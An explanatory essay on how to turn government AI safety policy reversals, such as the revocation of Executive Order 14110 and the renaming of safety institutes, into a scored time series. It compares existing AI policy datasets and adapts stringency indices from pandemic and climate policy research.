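# Coding government AI safety policy reversals into a time series

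## What counts as a policy reversal, and what is stringency?

Governments wrote many of their first AI safety policies in 2023 and 2024, and since January 2025 several have withdrawn, renamed or delayed some of them. Commentators tend to call all such acts reversals or rollbacks. To turn them into a time series, a coder (in social science, someone who sorts documents by fixed rules) reads each official act, dates it, and scores how far it moved the policy and in which direction. The aim is to find out whether governments now demand less of AI developers or mostly describe the same demands in other words. The scores in such a series are illustrative and do not come from a published index.

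Three cases anchor the series. In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, US President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI rules in five jurisdictions, describes how the order had required developers of advanced models to report the computing power used in training. In the same year, the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) sees this as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The European Union postponed the obligations that the AI Act, its general law on AI, imposes on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

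### Stringency, framing and a test to separate them

Stringency is how much a policy requires of those it covers, beyond what they would do without it. Framing is the words, names and stated aims a government uses to present a policy, apart from what the policy requires. A policy event is one dated official act that changes, or claims to change, a policy. A reversal is a policy event that goes back on an earlier measure, in substance or only in words.

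A law's stringency depends partly on what developers would have done without it. Suppose a law requires every large developer to publish a safety plan, and every large developer already publishes one. The law binds them, but its stringency is close to zero, at least until one of them wants to stop. Locking in good practice is still worth something, so a coder shouldn't score a rule from a single month's behavior. Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the law, so every score includes a guess about it, and the best a coder can do is write the guess down.

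Most events can be classified by asking whether a developer or an agency would have to do anything different the next day. Requests don't meet this test. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A company that ignores the pact may be embarrassed, but the pact imposes no legal duty on it.

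An order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026 shows where the test needs one repair. The order directs federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their own usage but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026). *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles while preserving legal language and historical records. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI" more than two months after the order.

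A policy changes stringency only if it changes what people have to do when they build, test, sell, buy, use or oversee AI systems. By that standard, the order telling US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" is almost entirely framing, because developers have to do nothing different and agencies have to change only their wording, on their websites for example. However, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If a later rule adopts a definition that covers more or fewer systems than the old one, stringency changes then, and the coder records a second event with its own date.

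### The text of a policy and its effects

Political scientists call what a government decides (its laws, orders and guidelines) a policy output, and what then happens in the world an outcome, or impact. People care about outcomes, and for a long time researchers on environmental policy used them to measure outputs, with pollution figures as a proxy for the strictness of pollution law.

Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, describe the problems with using emissions to measure policy. Emissions fall in a recession and shift with the mix of fuels, regardless of the law. National statisticians change their methods without outsiders noticing, and nobody knows how long a new standard takes to affect air pollution. They therefore counted governments' clean-air decisions directly, in 24 OECD countries from 1976 to 2003, and compared the counts with emissions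 of carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. In their first set of models, more and stricter policy mostly went with lower emissions per unit of GDP. Across the whole analysis, however, the link was too inconsistent for emissions to substitute for a direct measure of policy.

The substitution would be worse for AI. The closest equivalents to an emissions figure are incident counts and models' safety test results, and both depend on how capable the models are, how many people use them and how hard anyone looks for problems. Six months with few incidents after a revocation would not be evidence that the revoked order had been useless. The series therefore measures the text of a policy and its application: what the law requires, of whom, from what date, and whether a public body carries it out. A fall in stringency does not, by itself, show whether AI became more dangerous.

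Gravey and Jordan (2016) made the same choice in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, where they coded 47 reforms of EU environmental laws. They scored the direction of each change in the legislation and did not score the state of the environment.

### Six kinds of reversal

The word "reversal" covers at least six kinds of act, and the day-after test gives a different result for each. The date of application is the day people must start obeying an obligation, which is often later than the day the law enters into force.

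| Kind | What happens | Example | Does anyone have to act differently the day after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | An act ends the legal force of an earlier measure | Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Yes, where duties were still running; no, where the work was already done |
| Renaming | A body or policy gets a new name | The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Not because of the name |
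| Postponement | An act moves the date of application and leaves the obligation in law | The EU's later date for high-risk systems | Not at once; the difference appears on the old date of application |
| Narrowing | The measure stays, and covers fewer people or demands less | A 2010 EU regulation on eco-labels dropped trade unions from the groups to consult, as Gravey and Jordan recorded | Yes, for whatever the new text leaves out |
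| Replacement | A new measure takes the place of an old one | The EU's 2006 directive on bathing water removed 26 instruments and added 10, by Gravey and Jordan's count | It depends on the difference between the two texts |
| Non-enforcement | The text stays, and nobody applies it | A regulator keeps a testing rule on its books and opens no cases under it | On paper, no; in practice the duty lapses |

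Real events can combine these six types. After the January 2025 revocation, Trump issued a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a coder has to consider a rescission and perhaps a replacement together. Other events resemble one of the six types but don't qualify. The EU's withdrawal of its AI Liability Directive in 2025 was not a rescission, because the directive was still a proposal and imposed no duties on anyone.

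Non-enforcement is hard to code because there may be no specific act to which a date can be assigned. In work on EU environmental policy, Lenschow and colleagues (2020) advise scholars to watch implementing measures and patterns of enforcement for shifts too subtle to appear in the legislation. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level* (2020), cite research on how the US executive branch can weaken a policy through budget cuts and political appointments when it lacks the support of Congress.

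### How many measures, and how demanding

Knill and colleagues' clean-air study also draws the distinction between policy density and policy intensity that most later measurement uses. Policy density is the number of measures in a field. It has two parts: how many things the government regulates (the study listed 20, from lead in gasoline to ozone in the air) and how many instruments it uses to do so, such as bans, taxes and permits. Policy intensity is how demanding the measures are, in both the level of the requirement and its scope. For example, lowering an emission limit raises the level, while extending the same limit to smaller plants widens the scope.

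For density and intensity separately, Knill and colleagues added up the changes in each direction and subtracted:

net change up to year *t* = (*E*₁ + … + *E*ₜ) − (*D*₁ + … + *D*ₜ)

where *E* is the number of expansions in a year and *D* the number of cuts. Every event counts as one, however large. They considered measuring the size of each change and decided against it, on the ground that nobody can readily compare a tax rate with an emission standard. Over 24 countries and nearly three decades that seems a fair bargain. It is a poor one for a short AI series, in which a coder would give the deletion of a reporting duty the same weight as a small adjustment to its threshold.

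Density and intensity can move in opposite directions. A government that has to introduce a new law under a treaty may relax other rules to compensate the affected companies, so the number of measures rises while the burden falls. The two are easy to confuse in AI policy because Knill and colleagues' list of instruments includes voluntary agreements alongside taxes and bans. By that count, the self-policing pact of September 2026 makes American AI policy denser, though it doesn't oblige any company to do anything. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns of the same confusion in public debate, where people who mistake voluntary guidelines for binding rules think they are better protected than they are.

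Stringency, as defined above, is therefore much closer to intensity than to density. But intensity should also include the capacity to put rules into practice, meaning an agency with money and staff, and procedures that work. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) describes how the political scientists Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill separated this capacity, which they called formal intensity, from substantial intensity, the level and scope of the rules. A government can cut formal intensity without changing the law. Gravey and Jordan left it out of their 2016 coding because changes in it are hard to interpret without close knowledge of how each member state implements law. That was reasonable for a study of the whole EU, but only a handful of public bodies test AI models, so a coder can look at each of them.

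### Cuts in name only, and cuts that go by another name

Density and intensity describe what changed, but not whether politicians meant to change it or wanted anyone to notice. The standard treatment of those questions is *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), edited by Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and Héritier. In this field, "dismantling" means cutting, diminishing or removing existing policy. The book distinguishes four strategies, based on whether politicians decided to dismantle a policy and whether they wanted the public to see it.

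Dismantling by default involves no decision and attracts little attention. The government lets a policy decay by failing to adjust it, as when a benefit doesn't rise with inflation. An AI testing body whose budget stays flat while the number of models multiplies would be a similar case. In dismantling by shifting arena, the government quietly decides to hand the policy to another level or body, where it may fare worse. In active dismantling, politicians want to cut a policy, do cut it, and are happy for people to know. In dismantling by symbolic action, politicians loudly declare that they will cut a policy, but no corresponding change in the law follows. Bauer and Knill's examples of symbolic activity include relabeling policies and commissioning reports.

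An EU episode from 1992 is a good example of symbolic action. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the British government, which then held the EU's presidency, wanted a list of laws to abolish. The European Commission instead listed 20 proposals for *new* laws that it could drop. It listed no law already in force and made only vague promises to update existing legislation (Gravey and Jordan, 2020).

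A failed attempt at a real cut can look the same as an empty announcement, since both leave the law unchanged. Gravey and Jordan distinguish the two by what politicians do next. A government that commissions a report on red tape and stops there has acted symbolically, while one that goes on to build a coalition around the report and take it to the Council has moved toward active dismantling. The distinction hardly matters for a stringency score, but it matters a good deal for predicting the next event.

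The definition of a policy event includes acts that only *claim* to change a policy, so that a coder can record "announced as a cut, changed nothing". The 2016 study covered 19 laws that the Commission or member states had openly marked for cutting, which is where cuts were most likely to appear in EU environmental law. Three of the 19 were reformed without any dismantling. Cuts were the least frequent direction of change overall, behind expansion and no change, even among the 29 reforms that followed open calls to dismantle. A coder who had recorded those calls as cuts would have been wrong most of the time. Coders also can't rely on critics to correct the record, because a minister who wants credit for cutting red tape and a campaigner who wants to raise the alarm both have reason to treat a change of name as a change of substance.

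The opposite error is to miss a real cut because the government presents it as continuity or doesn't announce it. Radaelli and Rangoni observe that small reductions are more common and less overt than outright termination, and that they often take the form of non-decisions. The American testing center may be an example. After the "super intelligence" order, it was renamed for the second time in under two years, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But by August 2026 members of Congress were already asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in November it still had no permanent director, according to ABC News. Testing models without publishing the results gives the public less information, and a coder who tracked only the name changes would miss when publication stopped.

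There is no reason to expect the imaginary cuts that coders record to offset the real ones they miss. A government that wants credit for deregulating will announce more cuts than it makes, while one that fears blame will leave some of its cuts unannounced. A coder who works from press releases will therefore rank the first government as the greater deregulator even where the second has cut more.

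## Can existing AI policy datasets show a reversal?

A simple way to test a dataset is to look up a well-known reversal, such as the revocation of Executive Order 14110. The order appears in at least three public trackers, and each gives it a different status. Tech Policy Press' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a tracker entry last updated two days after Biden signed the order, lists it as "Published". AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory with Purdue University, labels the order defunct, but its page, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, gives no revocation date. Only Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* has both dates a time series needs: adoption on October 30,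 2023 and revocation on January 20, 2025.

At least one dataset records a reversal. The label "revoked" gives the direction and the date, but not how much the revocation removed. According to the Digital Policy Alert entry, the order gave officials 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development. That deadline passed in July 2024, about six months before Trump revoked the order. A revocation gets the same label whether the required work is already finished or still has to be done.

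### What each dataset records

AGORA's unit is the document, and each document has one current status (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Documentation*). Digital Policy Alert follows each policy through a life cycle of separate events (Fritz and Giardini, 2025, *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*). The AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI, counts laws passed. Its newest edition takes its international law counts from Digital Policy Alert's data (Stanford HAI, 2026, *AI Index Report 2026*).

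| | AGORA | Digital Policy Alert | AI Index law count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A document, with large mixed laws split into parts | A policy change and its events | An enacted law |
| Coverage | US federal laws, regulations and executive orders since 2020; other material as staff find it | Digital policy of all kinds in the G20, the EU and Switzerland, plus eight African countries added in 2025 | G20 countries, 2016–25 |
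| Dates | Proposal, and arrival at the current status | One for each event | Year of passage |
| Repealed measures | Status becomes "Defunct" | A new event, "revoked" | Stay in the total |
| Amended or delayed measures | No separate status | Can appear as further events | An amending law can count as a new law |
| Size | Over 1,000 documents in June 2026 | Over 3,800 policy changes by 2023 | 96 laws, adding up the country figures |

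The AGORA total comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026), which also reports 67 additions in four months. The Digital Policy Alert total comes from the University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert*. That total is several years old and covers far more than AI, so it gives little idea of how many AI policies the database holds now.

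AGORA's "Enacted" status covers both laws already in effect and laws that will take effect later, so the EU's high-risk obligations would be "Enacted" before and after the postponement. Digital Policy Alert can separate adoption from implementation. Its *Activity Tracker*, for example, gives August 7, 2025 as the implementation date of a French decree on illegal online content. Digital Policy Alert is therefore the better starting point for postponements, although a coder would still have to check that its staff had entered both the old and new dates of application.

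AGORA also overwrites earlier dates. Its schema has one field for the date of proposal and one for the date on which the document reached its current status, so when a legislature repeals a statute, the repeal date replaces the enactment date. A coder can recover some of the history by comparing copies of the dataset. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2024) dates from October 2024, before the US revocation, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) from June 2026. Any document marked "Enacted" in the first and "Defunct" in the second was relabelled between those dates. The team now updates the bulk files monthly, so recent changes can be dated more closely. But this method only dates the change to the record, and editors may notice a repeal late.

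AGORA's coverage is also limited. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports that 140 of the 168 documents AGORA's staff had fully annotated by July 2024 were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The archive has grown a great deal since, but its staff still collect European and British material only as they come across it. AGORA also leaves out unwritten practice, so it would not show that a testing body had lost half its staff or stopped publishing if nobody issued a document about it.

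The OECD runs a database through its AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), which dates from 2020. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes it as a comprehensive inventory of national strategies, policies and laws. That breadth is useful for finding events, and AGORA's staff use the observatory for this purpose. The database is less useful for measuring stringency, because it includes both non-binding strategies and laws with fines. Arnold and colleagues also criticize earlier trackers, including OECD.AI, because they tend not to explain how they choose documents and most lack the detailed metadata needed to analyze trends.

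### Why the number of laws never goes down

People are most likely to meet these data as a chart. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) plots the AI Index figures for the G20 as a running total. If *n* is the number of laws passed in a year, the total in year *t* is

*C*(*t*) = *n*(2016) + *n*(2017) + … + *n*(*t*)

*C* is a running total of laws passed, so it can't fall. Even if every G20 country repealed all its AI laws, *C* would not drop, and it might rise because the repealing acts would also be laws about AI. Subtracting repealed laws would capture outright repeals but no other kind of reversal. Colorado passed a broad law on AI and discrimination in 2024, and in 2025 its legislature delayed key compliance dates to mid-2026, which did not reduce the state's number of AI laws.

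The published total has gone down once, because Stanford HAI changed its method and data source rather than because of any change in policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 27 AI laws passed in the United States between 2016 and 2024. The 2026 edition lists 25 between 2016 and 2025, although Congress passed at least one more in the added year, the Take It Down Act on intimate deepfakes. Russia's total fell from 20 to 5. Stanford warns readers that the numbers may differ between editions. Joining the two editions into one series would wrongly suggest that Russia had repealed most of its AI laws.

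The chart omits all three anchor cases because none of them involves a law that it counts. Executive Order 14110 was not passed by a legislature, so it was never counted, and revoking it could not lower the total. The AI Act is probably the most demanding AI law in the G20, but it is missing because the 2026 edition's country figures have no entry for the European Union. The third case is the renaming of an institute, which is not a law.

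Our World in Data warns that the number of laws doesn't capture their importance. The total can also depend on whether a dataset counts whole laws or the provisions within them. The AI Index counted 221 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2024, of which four passed. Yet Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that, contrary to conventional wisdom, Congress had enacted many AI laws and provisions between 2020 and March 2025. Part of the difference presumably comes from the annual defense bill, which has AI provisions scattered through it. The AI Index counts the bill once, while AGORA's staff split it into parts.

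### When loosening a rule adds to the count

Another Stanford series, which counts US federal regulations related to AI, does include executive orders. The count was 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. Stanford's commentary describes federal policy as shifting toward deregulation in 2025, but the count does not show that shift.

The 58 include Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which told agencies to suspend or rescind actions under the Biden order that conflicted with the new policy. They also include a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Biden administration's rule on the "diffusion" of AI, which tightened export controls on advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, after four months. Each of the three adds one to the count, whether it created rules,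 removed them or challenged those of other governments.

An order that removes duties therefore increases policy density while reducing stringency. If agencies carry out such an order by publishing separate rescinding rules, each rule raises the count further. A coder could fix this by recording each entry's direction, as Knill and colleagues did for clean-air policy, but the published series has no column for it.

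The same thing happens in the states, where legislatures passed 131 AI bills in 2024 and 150 in 2025. Stanford HAI's list of prominent 2025 state laws includes Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits government restrictions on private computing, and a Texas law that legislators stripped of most of its private-sector obligations before passing it. The Montana act isn't purely deregulatory, because it also requires anyone who puts AI in control of critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The rise from 131 to 150 is weak evidence that state regulation increased overall, though it may well have.

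Counts also depend on the words legislators use. Stanford's state tracker includes a bill only if the final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the G20 count starts from searches for that phrase and others such as "machine learning". If American legislators adopted the term "super intelligence", which Trump ordered federal departments to use, these searches could miss new laws, and the change in wording would look like a fall in lawmaking. AGORA is less vulnerable to this problem because its screeners go by what a document covers and don't require the exact term.

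### One AGORA record, field by field

Scoring stringency requires more than a count, and AGORA's records are the most detailed described here. One of them covers Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which among other things sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models. Here is what a coder would get from that record, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, and from AGORA's schema.

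| What the coder needs | What AGORA has |
|---|---|
| Who issued the order | The Executive Office of the President |
| Date of the act | June 2, 2026, for both proposal and enactment |
| The text | A full unofficial copy, with a link to the official one |
| Who has to act | A yes/no field for the whole document, not shown on this record |
| Date of application | No field; the order's 30-day and 60-day deadlines are only in the text |
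| Binding or voluntary | No field |
| Which earlier measure it changes | No field |
| How demanding it is | No field |

The first three rows save a coder work, but the fourth can mislead. AGORA classes the 2023 order as one that primarily applies to the government, which is fair for the document as a whole, but the order also required developers to report the computing power they used. A coder who relied on the document-level field would miss the duty on companies that matters most to the series. The documentation also defines a column named "Primarily applies to the public sector" as describing the *private* sector, so a coder would be wise to check a few familiar documents before using it.

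AGORA's thematic tags won't show a reversal either. The 77 tags cover risks, harms, policy tools, incentives and sectors, and annotators apply them fairly consistently. When Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators, agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though it was as low as 0.43 for some tags. But the tag for evaluation covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the testing of AI systems. A law that requires developers to test their models and a guideline that suggests it would both get the tag, so the tag would remain if an amendment turned the requirement into a suggestion.

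The record for Executive Order 14409 has no tags yet, and a language model wrote its summary, which carries a notice that no editor has reviewed it. The summary covers the order's cyber defense measures and its benchmarking of AI models, but omits the voluntary access scheme and the clause stating that the section on frontier models authorizes no mandatory licensing. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which the summary wrongly describes as a measure that enhances "AI capacity".

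The team's own digest would not have solved the problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory's June 2026 roundup describes the access scheme as a framework through which developers give the government access to their models, but leaves out the word "voluntary". The omission is minor for a reader who wants to know what the order is about, but someone scoring stringency from that sentence could easily code the order as binding on AI developers.

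AGORA flags unreviewed machine-generated text, and users can filter it out. But staff publish a record as soon as they have screened the document and annotate it afterwards, so dropping unreviewed records will tend to remove the newest events from a time series first. It is safer to keep the record, ignore the unreviewed summary and read the order itself.

### Closer to a measure of stringency

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* comes closer to measuring stringency than any of these counts. It compares laws on eleven criteria, including enforcement, sanctions, reach and how far a law has been implemented, and covers only measures that the researchers consider legally binding or on the way to becoming so. The researchers chose criteria that a reader can assess with little discretion, and interviewed regulators and independent experts in each jurisdiction. They applied the criteria to the EU's AI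 Act, Executive Order 14110, China's interim rules on generative AI, and Canadian and Brazilian legislation.

This is a snapshot of five measures, though, and showing a reversal requires scoring the same measure at least twice. The status criterion tracks whether a measure has been formally adopted, so it wouldn't register the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which had been adopted. The criteria for enforcement and sanctions would be more informative, but a coder would have to reapply them each time the law changed and score each duty in it separately.

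## How can a legal change be given a score and a date?

To score a duty each time the law changes, a coder needs one rule for turning legal text into a number and another for choosing the day on which the number changes. Researchers on pandemic and climate policy have already written such rules. This section describes three of their methods step by step, including how each handles the withdrawal of a policy, because a method that works well for new laws can still record a repeal incorrectly.

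### A score for every day

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker has scores for more than 180 countries, day by day from January 1, 2020. Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, explain how about 400 volunteers produced them. For each type of policy, the volunteers picked a level on a ranked scale that starts at 0 for no measure. The scale for school closures runs up to 3, for example, and the one for limits on gatherings up to 4. For many types they also set a flag, which is 1 if the policy applied throughout the country and 0 if it applied only in part of it. A formula turns the level and the flag into a score between 0 and 100:

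*I* = 100 × (*v* − 0.5 × (*F* − *f*)) / *N*

Here *v* is the level on that day and *N* is the highest level on the scale. *F* is 1 if that type of policy has a flag and 0 if it doesn't, and *f* is the flag's value. A policy that covers only one region therefore loses half a level. If *v* is 0, the score is 0.

The tracker's Stringency Index is the plain average of nine of these scores. Here is one day in an invented country.

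| Policy | Level | Highest level | Where it applies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 3 | 3 | One region | 83.3 |
| Workplace closures | 2 | 3 | Whole country | 66.7 |
| Cancelled public events | 2 | 2 | Whole country | 100 |
| Limits on gatherings | 3 | 4 | Whole country | 75 |
| Public transport closures | 0 | 2 | Nowhere | 0 |
| Stay-at-home rules | 1 | 3 | Whole country | 33.3 |
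| Limits on internal movement | 1 | 2 | One region | 25 |
| Limits on international travel | 3 | 4 | No flag | 75 |
| Public information campaign | 2 | 2 | Whole country | 100 |

The school score is 100 × (3 − 0.5) / 3 = 83.3. The nine scores add up to 558.3, so the index is 62.0. If the government lets the schools reopen the next day, their score drops to 0 and the index to 52.8. If it recommends that schools stay closed instead of ordering it, their score falls but stays above 0, because the scales also cover recommendations.

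The index averages nine policies, so even the complete repeal of one looks small. Reopening schools, for example, moves the index by 9.3 points. Hale and colleagues warn users not to read too much into single-digit changes, which may reflect only a slight difference in geographic coverage.

The treatment of missing data is a bigger problem for studying reversals. A missing value counts as 0, so if the volunteers can't find out whether a rule is still in place, the index falls just as it would after a repeal. Hale and colleagues chose this method to avoid generalizing from limited information, and they acknowledge that it penalizes countries with poor records.

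The index can also miss a repeal. When a local rule is stricter than the national one, the volunteers record the local rule, so a government could lift its national rule and barely change its score if one region kept its own. In the US, a single strict state law could similarly hide the end of a federal duty. For some countries, the project also publishes data that cover only one level of government's actions. A federal series should do the same and count only federal duties.

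The article just described is a better source for the formula than a later working paper, *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2022). One sentence in the working paper mistakenly subtracts the half point from policies that apply everywhere, so a regional closure would score higher than a national one.

### From tax rates to a scale of 0 to 6

Many climate policies already include a number, such as a tax in dollars per tonne or an emission limit in milligrams per cubic metre, but the units differ. *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) converts 13 policies in 40 countries to a common scale from 0 (no policy) to 6 (most stringent), with one value per year from 1990 to 2020.

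The cut-offs come from the data. For example, some countries require a certain percentage of electricity to come from renewable sources. Among country-years with such a rule, the 10th percentile is a requirement of 2% and the 90th is 17%. Kruse and colleagues divide this 15-point gap into five steps of 3 points. A requirement of up to 5% scores 1, up to 8% scores 2, and so on, and anything above 17% scores 6. For four policies with very uneven distributions, they use the 25th and 75th percentiles instead.

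They then sort the policies into three groups and give each group a third of the total. Within the first two groups, every policy has an equal share.

| Group | Policies | Share of the total for each |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based, such as carbon taxes | 6 | About 5.5% |
| Limits and standards | 4 | About 8.3% |
| Technology support | Research spending; price support for solar; price support for wind | About 16.5% for research, 8.3% for each of the others |

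When a country repeals a policy, that policy's score becomes 0. Repealing a carbon tax that scored 6 lowers the total by 0.33, while repealing a limit on nitrogen oxides that also scored 6 lowers it by 0.50. The second drop is larger because emission limits share their third of the total with fewer other policies, not because Kruse and colleagues judged them to matter 50% more than carbon taxes. A coder who sorts AI duties into groups would be setting weights in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

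A partial cut may not change the score at all. A carbon tax gains a point for every $10 per tonne, up to a top score of 6 for any tax above $50. Cutting the tax from $120 to $60 would therefore leave the score unchanged, while cutting it from $51 to $49 would lower it by a point.

The score can also fall when the law hasn't changed. For emissions trading, Kruse and colleagues measure stringency by the average price of a permit. In 2007 the price in the EU's scheme dropped to zero, because the pilot phase had more permits than emissions and companies couldn't keep the spare ones for the following year. A recession can lower the price too. AI rules that apply above a threshold of computing power pose a similar problem. They cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, even though their text stays the same.

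Some governments used to guarantee wind and solar producers a fixed price and later switched to auctions. Kruse and colleagues sensibly enter the auction price in place of the guaranteed one, so their index doesn't register the switch as a repeal. Similarly, when a government revokes one AI order and issues another, a coder should check the new text for a counterpart to each old duty before recording a loss.

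Their rule for missing data has the opposite bias to the Oxford one. If the latest figure for an emission limit is missing, they repeat the previous year's value, which would hide a recent repeal. There are few enough AI measures that a coder needs neither assumption, and it is better to mark the value as unknown and read the law.

### Six features of a policy

*Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) scores policies on their design, which allows comparison of instruments that have no tax rate to convert into a score, such as strategies, voluntary agreements and licensing rules. It scores energy policies in Austria, Germany and the UK from 0 to 1 on each of six features.

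| Feature | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Objectives | A target close to a benchmark, such as an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 |
| Scope | More groups and more energy sources covered |
| Integration | Links to other policies, and above all a place in a package with an overarching framework |
| Budget | More spending, or higher costs imposed, relative to the country's finances |
| Implementation | A quarter point each for assigned actors and rules, a single responsible body, a fixed procedure, and sanctions |
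| Monitoring | Half a point for any monitoring, and a full point if a separate body does it |

A policy's score is the average of its six feature scores, and a country's score is the sum over all its policies. Abolishing a policy removes its score from the sum, while amending it changes only the scores of the affected features. The method therefore detects partial cuts, such as the abolition of an independent monitor, better than a simple count does.

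However, averaging can understate the effect of removing a law's penalties. Suppose a law scores 0.5 for objectives, 0.6 for scope, 0.5 for integration, 0.2 for budget, 1 for implementation and 0.5 for monitoring, for an average of 0.55. If the government then removes all penalties for ignoring the law, implementation falls from 1 to 0.75 and the average falls to 0.51, which is still more than 90% of the original score. That may be acceptable in a study of how much effort governments put into designing climate policy, but it would be a serious defect in a series about whether AI developers have to do anything.

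Eliminating a policy's budget can make the policy look stronger, because Schaffrin and colleagues leave a feature out of the average when it doesn't apply, as with framework laws that have no substantial budget. If the government in the example cut the budget to nothing and the coder scored it as 0, the average would fall from 0.55 to 0.52. If the coder decided that budget no longer applied, the average would rise to 0.62 because it would include only the other five features.

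### An illustrative score for AI obligations

The scheme used here for AI policy is an illustration, and no institution publishes its scores. It takes the daily series and the deduction for partial coverage from the Oxford tracker, and the habit of looking inside each measure from Schaffrin and colleagues. But it multiplies where they average:

score = weight × bindingness × scope × application

A coder applies the formula to each obligation separately, so an order that requires companies to report and agencies to write guidelines gets at least two scores.

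- Weight is how much the duty demands compared with other duties. It is 1 unless the coder gives a reason for another value, and other weights would produce other totals.
- Bindingness is 0 if there is no measure, 1/3 if the measure is voluntary, 2/3 if it binds government bodies only, and 1 if it binds AI developers.
- Scope is the share of the intended targets that the duty covers.
- Application is 1 if the duty applies on the day in question and 0 if it doesn't.

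Suppose 20 companies develop the kind of model a law addresses, and the law requires 8 of them to report their safety tests. Scope is then 8/20, or 0.40. The table shows how different acts change the score.

| What the government does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the duty as it is | 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 |
| Renames it | 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 |
| Exempts 4 of the 8 companies | 1 × 1 × 0.20 × 1 | 0.20 |
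| Makes it voluntary | 1 × 1/3 × 0.40 × 1 | 0.13 |
| Suspends it for a year | 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0 | 0 |
| Repeals it | 1 × 0 × 0.40 × 0 | 0 |

The size of an event is the score after it minus the score before it. Making the duty voluntary has a size of −0.27, and the exemption has a size of −0.20. This avoids the problem in Knill and colleagues' clean-air counts, where every cut had the same size. Because the factors are multiplied, a duty scores 0 if it binds nobody, covers nobody or doesn't apply yet, even if its other factors are high.

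Scoring voluntary measures at 1/3 is debatable, because they fail the day-after test and on a strict reading should score 0. The case for a higher score is that companies sometimes do what a government asks, and a coder may want to distinguish a government that still asks for safety tests from one that has dropped the subject. The Oxford tracker also scores advice above 0. But the 0.13 does not represent a remaining legal demand. A reader who cares only about legal duties can set the value to 0, which changes the event in the example to −0.40.

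Calculating scope requires a fixed list of intended targets. If the government exempts 4 companies and the coder also removes them from the list, the law covers 4 companies out of 16 and scope falls only to 0.25. If the coder counts only the companies the law still covers as intended targets, scope is 1 and the exemption has raised the score. The coder should draw up the list once and recalculate scope only when an act changes who is covered. This also prevents the coder from recording the effects of cheaper computing as a change in the law.

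If an order gives an agency a one-time task, such as writing a guideline, application is 1 until the agency finishes and 0 afterwards, so revoking the order later does not lower the score.

### Ranked categories are not quantities

It is reasonable to rank a duty on developers as more binding on them than a duty on government agencies, and a duty on agencies as more binding than a request. But scoring the four levels of bindingness as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 also assumes that the three steps between them are equal. Under this scoring, dropping a voluntary code is as large a cut as taking a legal duty off developers and leaving it on agencies. Few people would agree, and no measurement could settle the matter.

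When the bindingness of one duty changes, the spacing between the values affects the size of the event but not its direction, as long as the values keep their order. When a coder adds duties together, the spacing can change the direction too. Suppose a government repeals one duty that bound all developers and gives its own agencies two new duties, with weight and scope at 1 throughout. The loss is 1 and the gain is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33, so the total rises by 0.33 and the two acts together count as tightening. With the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the gain is 0.8, so the total falls by 0.2 and the same acts count as loosening.

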